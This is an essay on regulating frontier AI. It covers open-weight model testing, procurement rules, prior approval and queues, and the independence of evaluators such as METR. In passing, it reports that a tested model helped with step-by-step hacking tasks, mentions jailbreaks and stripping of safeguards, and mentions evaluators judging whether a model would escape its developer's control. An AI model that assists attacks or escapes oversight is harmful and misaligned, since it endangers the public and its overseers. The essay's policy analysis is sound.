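Europe's rules apply to any developer that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order a recall and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Z.ai the higher figure would be €15 million, well over a tenth of its 2025 revenue. Collecting a fine from a company in Beijing would be hard, and a recall would not affect existing copies of a model.

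The EU has a better way to deal with a developer that stays out of its market. If the developer clearly excludes its model from the EU and a European company builds it into a product anyway, the European company takes over the developer's duties. Importers of toys and machinery have similar responsibilities. American law could require any company that sells access to a foreign model to show that the model has undergone the same tests as a domestic one.

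Testing an open-weight model does not require its developer's cooperation, whereas testers of a closed model depend on the access its developer chooses to give them. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, ran it on its own servers and published the results on 8 July, 22 days after the release. It found that the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten tasks that involved building an attack step by step. CAISI did not remove the model's own safeguards, so it describes these results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. Because this kind of testing starts after the weights are released, its results come too late to stop the release.

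After an open-weight model is released, governments can still regulate the companies that distribute and run it. The largest models are hard to run privately. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up for running it uses at least 64 AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Most users will therefore rent access from a cloud company, which can monitor use and block customers much as a closed developer does. This control weakens over time. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year. Once people can run equally capable models themselves, governments have to rely on punishing misuse and improving defences.

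According to the Hindustan Times article, some officials in the Trump administration wanted to put Chinese developers on trade blacklists or warn American companies against their models. A blacklist would exclude a Chinese model even if it were harmless and permit an American one even if it were dangerous, so it would protect American developers more reliably than it protected the public. Concern about data going to China is reasonable when a Chinese company hosts the model, but it hardly applies when an American bank runs a copy on its own machines.

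### OpenAI's proposal for government purchasing

OpenAI has proposed banning federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not been evaluated. The ban would also cover products that rely on such models, if agencies bought them for sensitive work. It would apply equally to all developers, including OpenAI. The proposal requires an evaluation but sets no passing score.

Evaluators would assess each system as deployed, with its safeguards, instead of the bare model. This is the right test for a government buyer, because an agency uses the whole system. It also gives open-weight models a fair chance in principle, since a contractor could add its own filters to GLM-5.2 and have the combined system tested.

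OpenAI could pay for one evaluation of its hosted system and then sell that system to every agency. If 20 contractors each hosted the same open-weight model in their own way, they might need 20 evaluations. At the hypothetical price of $400,000 used earlier, those would cost $8 million in total, compared with $400,000 for OpenAI. A reusable evaluation could reduce that total, but a developer that gives its model away has little reason to pay for one, and a contractor that paid for one would be helping its competitors.

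Developers of open models may have no way to apply for a review. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking risks of frontier models has so far left out open models. If agencies recognised only evaluations under that framework, they would have to reject every open frontier model, including those nobody had found dangerous.

As it stands, the proposed rule is neutral but would probably work as a procurement barrier. CAISI could remove most of the barrier by evaluating each leading open-weight model once, at public expense, and then requiring only a short check of each contractor's set-up. It has already done much of the evaluation for GLM-5.2. Even then, the rule would protect the government as a customer but do little to protect anyone else, because criminals can use the models without a federal contract.

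### One standard for open and closed models

A law can hold open and closed models to the same limit on risk while letting each developer meet it in its own way. Let D be the harm a model would be expected to cause, beyond what existing tools allow, if everyone could use it without safeguards. Let b be the share of that harm that gets past the safeguards on a hosted model, and s the chance that its weights leak. The risk is then roughly

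risk = D × ((1 − s) × b + s)

Publishing the weights makes s equal to 1, so the risk is D. The table uses invented figures and a limit of $10 million.

| Model | D | b | s | Risk | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest model, open weights | $8 million | Irrelevant | 100% | $8 million | Yes |
| Dangerous model, open weights | $100 million | Irrelevant | 100% | $100 million | No |
| Dangerous model, hosted, strong safeguards | $100 million | 5% | 2% | $6.9 million | Yes |
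| Dangerous model, hosted, weak safeguards | $100 million | 50% | 2% | $51 million | No |

Any developer could release the modest model freely. A closed developer would get credit for being closed only if its safeguards and security worked, and a company with hundreds of known jailbreaks might well fail. No regulator could measure D this precisely, but it could sort models into a few bands using tests in which experts strip the safeguards from an open-weight model and try to break those on a hosted one.

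This standard would still fall harder on open-weight developers at the top of the market, because they cannot use safeguards to reduce the risk. Closed developers would gain from that and would have reason to exaggerate D. The regulator should therefore put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict the release of a model near the limit, and let outside researchers repeat the tests.

A developer whose model fails could still retrain it without the dangerous material, offer it as a hosted service and give vetted researchers the weights, or delay the open release until defenders had prepared. For a model that is dangerous mainly because it finds flaws in software, six months of early access for the people who maintain that software might bring D below the limit. The same delay would lower D much less for a model that could help someone make a virus, because developing and distributing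 a vaccine usually takes far longer than fixing a browser.

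## Prior approval, audits and the independence of evaluators

Any limit on risk requires somebody to decide whether a model is within it. Whether developers must wait for that decision, and who can refuse approval, matters a great deal to newcomers.

A disclosure rule gives nobody the power to delay a model's release. The FRONTIER Act would require every frontier developer to publish a report on a new model before or at release, but no official has to read it first, so the developer can release the model the same day. Larger developers would also have to register with the Commerce Department before developing or running a frontier model. Under the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, they would only have to file their details and pay a fee, and officials would have no stated ground for refusing, as they would with a licence.

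A company that newly counts as "large" under the bill would have 90 days to hire an outside auditor, who would check every year whether it had followed its own safety framework. The auditor could not delay a release but could turn down the work, which matters if few auditors are qualified. Audits can be much weaker. Under the accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September, a committee of each company's own board reviews the audit reports, and there is no formal enforcement, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

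Prior approval keeps a model off the market until a reviewer approves it. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposes a standards body that would move towards this in stages. Developers would at first volunteer their frontier models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

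| Rule | What a new firm must do | Wait before release | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Test the model and publish a report | None | Nobody |
| Outside audit | Hire an auditor, open its records, publish the findings | None, unless release depends on the audit | An auditor can refuse the customer but not the model |
| Prior approval | Submit the model and pass | Until the decision, plus any queue | The approving body |

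### Aircraft, drugs and the queue

People on both sides compare AI with aircraft and drugs. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei wants an agency modeled on the FAA, the aviation safety regulator, that could block a release from the agency's first day. Tech Jack Solutions' *Hassett Names FDA Drug-Testing as the Model for Federal Pre-Release AI Review* reports that Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, has said companies should release models only after proving them safe, "just like an FDA drug".

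David Sacks cites the same two agencies as a warning because they take years to approve new products. In August 2026 he called the proposed standards body a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted that "all these models are gonna get lined up in a queue", that China would win as a result, and that the scheme would become "pure regulatory capture" (Freedom Bunker reprints the remarks). According to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026), he had thought a month earlier that the idea had merit and was better than direct government regulation. In August he explained his change of view by saying that the body would not really be self-regulating, since it would report to the government and approve models before release.

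He is right that approval takes years. The FAA says that certifying a new type of aircraft can take five to nine years. A new drug spends most of its time in the company's own trials, after which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) aims to review a standard application in about ten months. But airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, and a drug patent lasts 20 years. Neither timetable would make sense for an AI model, because even a ten-month review could last longer than the model stays at the frontier.

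Whether a queue forms depends mostly on spare capacity. Suppose six developers each release four frontier models a year, and a team of testers needs an average of two weeks for each model. One team could test all 24 and would be busy 92 percent of the time. But if releases come at random and some tests run long, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 24 weeks before testing starts. With a second team, the average wait drops to about four days. The DMV comparison is therefore a strong objection to an underfunded tester, but it carries little weight if the tester has the budget to be idle half the time.

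Newcomers can also fare worse in drug approval when nobody has captured the agency. In Daniel Carpenter's 2004 model of drug approval, the first companies to treat a disease can expect quicker decisions than later ones, even when the later drugs are better, because patients press the agency hardest when they have no treatment. An AI agency might similarly decide quickly on a leading developer's system because customers were waiting for it, and take longer over a system from a little-known challenger.

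A regulator's power to refuse approval is of little use if the applicant does the checking. The FAA lets manufacturers' own employees do much of the certification work, including on the Boeing 737 MAX. After two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, congressional investigators blamed both Boeing and the FAA's weak oversight.

### When delay hurts a challenger more

A leading developer might earn $500 million a month from its current model, after the cost of serving customers, and expect to earn $600 million a month from a new one. A three-month wait to release the new model would cost it $300 million, but it would still earn $1.5 billion from the current one during that time.

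A challenger earns $2 million a month from an old model that few people want and would earn $30 million a month from its new one. It spends $25 million a month on staff and chips and has $90 million in the bank. The wait costs it $84 million in revenue, much less than the leader loses. But the wait also uses up $69 million of its cash, and the remaining $21 million would last less than a month. If the challenger had released the new model immediately, it would have been making a profit.

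The challenger's model also becomes less competitive while it waits for approval. If it is three months ahead of the best free downloadable model, a three-month wait removes its main selling point, unless the free model has to wait too. But a foreign open-weight model might already be on people's computers.

The reverse holds when only the leader has to wait, as under the pause on self-improvement that Amodei proposes for frontier companies. It can also hold when everyone waits but the leader goes first. The regulator may need months to work out how to test a new ability, and later applicants then benefit from the tests it developed while reviewing the leader's application. American law similarly lets makers of generic drugs rely on the original company's safety evidence instead of repeating the trials. An AI regulator could let a start-up that made small changes to an existing model rely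 on that model's evaluation.

### Making approval quicker and fairer

A statutory deadline limits the damage a slow agency can do. Since 1992 drug companies have paid the FDA fees that fund extra reviewers, and in return the agency has aimed to finish reviews by target dates. But a 2008 study by Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs approved just before the deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. The FDA disputed some of the data, but the finding is still a reason to give an agency enough staff to meet its deadlines.

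OpenAI's proposal would let a developer release its model if the government misses the deadline. The countdown should start only when the testers have the model and everything they need to run it, or a developer could use up the time by handing things over slowly. This permission should apply only to hosted models, because nobody can recall published weights if a late test finds a serious danger. Since that would leave open-weight developers waiting longer, their models should be tested first.

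Court review protects a developer from an agency that is wrong or vindictive, but not quickly. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could demand a hearing, with a decision due within 30 days, and the order would lapse within 45 days unless the Secretary issued a final one. The final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. Until it was issued, courts could intervene only on constitutional claims. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan points out that the Secretary would bear the burden of justifying the order at the hearing. Even so, the challenger in the example could have spent more than a third of its cash before a judge saw the case. Anthropic suggests letting emergency measures expire unless a court upholds them within a set period. This would suit a small company better if the period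 were a couple of weeks.

Equal treatment of developers is hard to write into law. Anthropic's framework would forbid an agency to favour or disfavour a developer on grounds unrelated to its model's evaluation record or dangerous capabilities. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier instead asks whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If two models were equally likely to help someone make a biological weapon, but one had 100 million users and the other 10,000, the popular model could pass while the other failed, because it would have far larger benefits to set against the risk. A limit on risk alone would treat the two models the same.

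Out of concern for newcomers, Amuse on X calls for published waiting times, written reasons for every rejection, and the right to take assessment evidence from one evaluator to another. These measures are cheap and would help. Waiting times would be more useful if the agency broke them down by size of developer, since anyone could then see whether the leading developers were being approved faster.

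### Who would do the testing

The obvious candidate for an independent evaluator is a government body, which has no customers to please. The United States has one, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, formerly CAISI), but the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that it has no permanent head and gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has also stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this could bring the center more money and influence, while others fear that politicians will alter or suppress its findings.

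A government tester can also be captured through its budget or its staff. Congress can underfund it, a president can use it against a company he dislikes, and employees can be lenient with a lab that might hire them. But excluding everyone who has worked in the industry would rule out many of the people who know how to test frontier models. According to Kahn, the administration replaced its first choice to lead the center because he had once worked for Anthropic.

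The FRONTIER Act would require each very large developer to retain a private verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would assess the developer at least every six months and send its report to the developer and the department at the same time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes this model, argues that competing verifiers will improve their methods faster than legislators can rewrite a statute. Fathom also wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

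The developer would choose and pay its verifier, however, which would encourage it to look for a lenient one. To guard against this, the bill would let the department revoke the licence of a verifier whose clients turned out to be unsafe, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the client had ignored its advice. The Government Accountability Office would also report every year on whether there were enough verifiers, what kept new ones out and how independent they were. But a verifier would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless someone could prove wilful misconduct, so it would face little risk of liability for careless work.

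The bill's timetable also makes no allowance for a later shortage of verifiers. The duty to retain one would not begin until a year after the department had licensed the first verifier with room for a client, which gives the market time to develop. After that, a company that grew into the top tier would have 90 days to retain a verifier, even if all of them were fully booked. If it took six months to find one, it could be fined up to $1 million a day for the three months after the deadline, or about $90 million in total. A simple fix would be to suspend the duty for any company that could show that every licensed verifier had turned it away.

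Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, would give private bodies a larger role. (Clark is the Anthropic co-founder who answered Sacks in 2025.) The government would set outcomes, such as a low accident rate for driverless cars, then license private regulators and audit them against those outcomes. Companies would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, which could write its own rules and penalise violations. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to produce better technology for checking AI systems, such as software that continually samples a bank's transactions.

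Judging private regulators by their results should work best where failures are frequent enough to count, and catastrophes are too rare for that. Suppose two private regulators each oversee three developers. One keeps the yearly chance of a disaster at each developer to 1 percent, and the other lets it reach 2 percent. After ten years, the careful regulator has a 74 percent chance of having had no disasters, and the careless one still has a 55 percent chance. The government could not tell them apart by results, and the careless one would probably be cheaper. To catch it, officials would have to run their own tests. Thomas (2026) observes in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that this duplicates the work the private regulators are there to do.

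Thomas and Hassabis prefer a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. Every such firm has to join, and their fees make up most of its $1.3 billion budget. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves its rules, can overturn its decisions, and requires most of its directors to come from outside the industry. An AI version could pay market salaries and change its tests in weeks. Congress could also allow it to coordinate safety standards without breaking antitrust law.

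Kahn finds FINRA's record with large members discouraging. A former head of enforcement said its fines were so low that some big brokerages found it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. When FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokers as "restricted", it labelled none in the first year, although a consulting firm identified at least 13 that seemed to qualify. An AI body would have perhaps a dozen members, and Thomas would give each one a seat on the board, so competitors would help decide the tests a challenger's model must pass. He sees little danger of entrenchment because compliance is cheap compared with training a frontier model. That is a fair point about fees, but it doesn't address delays or tests that happen to suit the members' own models.

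Hassabis would reserve seats on the body for independent experts and open-source developers, and would exempt non-frontier models made by start-ups and universities. The body would also choose the benchmarks that decide which models count as frontier, so its members would influence who is covered. Morgan (2026) objects in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* that the arrangement conflicts with the US Constitution. Thomas answers that it would satisfy the limits on giving public power to private bodies if a government agency had the final say over rules and penalties.

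### The dispute over METR

METR, the non-profit that Amodei named as a possible embedded evaluator, began as a team inside a research centre run by a former OpenAI employee and became independent in 2023. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, and its staff include former Anthropic employees. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports that it raised $71 million in six months, seven times what CAISSI gets in a year. METR says it takes no money from the AI companies whose models it evaluates, or from their employees. But it accepts free access to their models and a large amount of free computing to run them, which it needs for its tests.

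Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few people, Anthropic could withdraw METR's access at any time, and METR would probably have to recuse itself under the independence rules that govern accountants. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building that some lab staff also use.

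Another critic, the Substack writer Kevin Bass, alleges that METR depends on foundations that benefit from Anthropic's rising value, through shares that the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz donated. Protos relayed the claim in *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* without checking it. Moskovitz says the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. The head of Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker that Bass says supports METR, replied that the shares did not go to his organisation.

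METR's rule addresses the most direct conflict of interest, payment by the company under evaluation. By that standard, METR is more independent than Accenture, which Anthropic pays. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. But METR's rule does not cover friendships, future jobs, donors' investments or the fear of losing access.

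These ties show that METR could be biased, but not that it has been. METR has also volunteered unflattering facts about itself, including two security incidents this year. A better test of bias would be to give the same model to METR and to evaluators without such ties, then compare their findings. The comparison should include a competitor's model as well as Anthropic's, because Gyges thinks METR would be unable to restrain Anthropic, while Sacks objects to METR policing Anthropic's rivals.

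The problem extends beyond one organisation. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes overlapping boards and donors among the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises the forum's standard on conflicts of interest. The standard covers current employment but not recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers, and donors need not disclose their stakes in AI companies. An evaluator could therefore meet the standard while negotiating for a job at the lab being evaluated. The forum could fix these drafting faults fairly easily, but its standard does not adequately address evaluators' fear of losing access, which only a law could remove.

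An evaluator's contacts with a company's staff can become a source of dispute. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with the evaluator METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

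Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the messages and the policies. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in its secrets, but an evaluator can do little if employees fear being fired for a candid answer. A law could reduce such disputes by listing what staff may tell an accredited evaluator and protecting anyone who answers the evaluator's questions in good faith. Anthropic's framework would ban retaliation against people who report concerns to the authorities or "other appropriate recipients", and legislators could specify that these recipients include evaluators.

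### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on how to keep auditors honest comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), a study by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution every year. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, as a developer would under the FRONTIER Act.

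The researchers studied 473 plants with the state regulator over two years. About half kept the usual system. For the rest, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover a proper audit. Technical staff from engineering colleges repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, the auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

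Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit on particulate matter (fine dust and soot), but 59 percent actually did. Many of the auditors' readings were suspiciously just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and most of the drop came from the worst polluters.

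The experiment tested the reforms as a package, so nobody knows how much random assignment would have achieved without the re-checks. But it shows that who pays an auditor and who checks its work can matter a great deal, even when the law and the plants are the same.

The incentive problem is almost the same in AI, since an evaluator that depends on a lab for its next contract has the same reason to please it. But an AI evaluator's findings can be harder to check. A second team can remeasure a chimney's emissions and compare them with a legal limit. It can also rerun a test of a model's hacking ability, but two honest experts may still disagree about whether the model would escape its developer's control. A regulator could test how well evaluators make such judgements by giving them a model in which it had hidden a fault and seeing who found it.

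Random assignment also works less well when there are few evaluators. Gujarat had many auditors and hundreds of plants, whereas the United States has perhaps six frontier developers and a dozen evaluation groups, several of which share donors. An embedded evaluator needs months to learn how a company works, so a company could not switch evaluators with every new model. Assigning an evaluator at random for two or three years, and not allowing the company to dismiss it, would keep most of the benefit.

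The plants also reduced their pollution because the regulator could punish them, in extreme cases by closing them. An honest AI evaluation may change very little if nobody can act on it.

### Safeguards worth having

Pooled funding, random assignment and re-checks have the strongest evidence behind them and should be used together. Covered developers would pay into a fund based on their revenue, and a public body would assign evaluators at random and pay them from the fund. With 24 frontier models a year, repeating one evaluation in five would mean about five repeats. At the $400,000 price used earlier, these would cost about $2 million a year, which is too little to justify leaving them out.

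Disclosing conflicts of interest is a necessary but weak safeguard. In laboratory experiments that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005, advisers who had to disclose a conflict gave more biased advice than those who did not, and the people they advised did not discount that advice enough. Evaluators should disclose jobs, job offers, shares, close relationships and major donors' stakes, but because disclosure is not enough, anyone with a serious conflict should also stay off the case.

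Evidence is mixed on cooling-off periods, which stop evaluators from joining a company soon after evaluating it. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. A study of SEC lawyers by Ed deHaan and colleagues found that those who left to defend companies had generally been tougher enforcers, perhaps because they wanted to show off their skill. It seems reasonable to bar evaluators for a year or so from joining a company they have personally evaluated. A long ban on working anywhere in the industry would drive away the people a testing organization most needs, especially if the organization did not pay them during the wait.

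Pay may matter more. If a well-paid researcher earns about $500,000 a year, CAISI's whole budget would cover 20 of them and leave nothing for computers. Congress already lets the SEC pay more than most agencies, and it could do the same for AI testers. Even if most testing stays private, the government needs enough experts of its own to repeat evaluations and recognise bad ones.

The tester should publish the reasons for every decision, with dangerous details removed, so that rejected developers can compare their cases with those that passed. Public interest groups and small developers should have seats on the board that sets the tests and fees. Daniel Schwarcz, in the book on capture that Carpenter and Moss edited, found some evidence that funded consumer representatives had influenced American insurance regulators. Public interest groups on an AI board would also need funding, to pay technical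 staff, or the leading labs would win the arguments about measurement. Small developers know most about fees, waiting times and whether a test assumes a large company's equipment. But they would also gain from a lower safety standard, so independent members should hold the majority when the board decides what counts as a pass.
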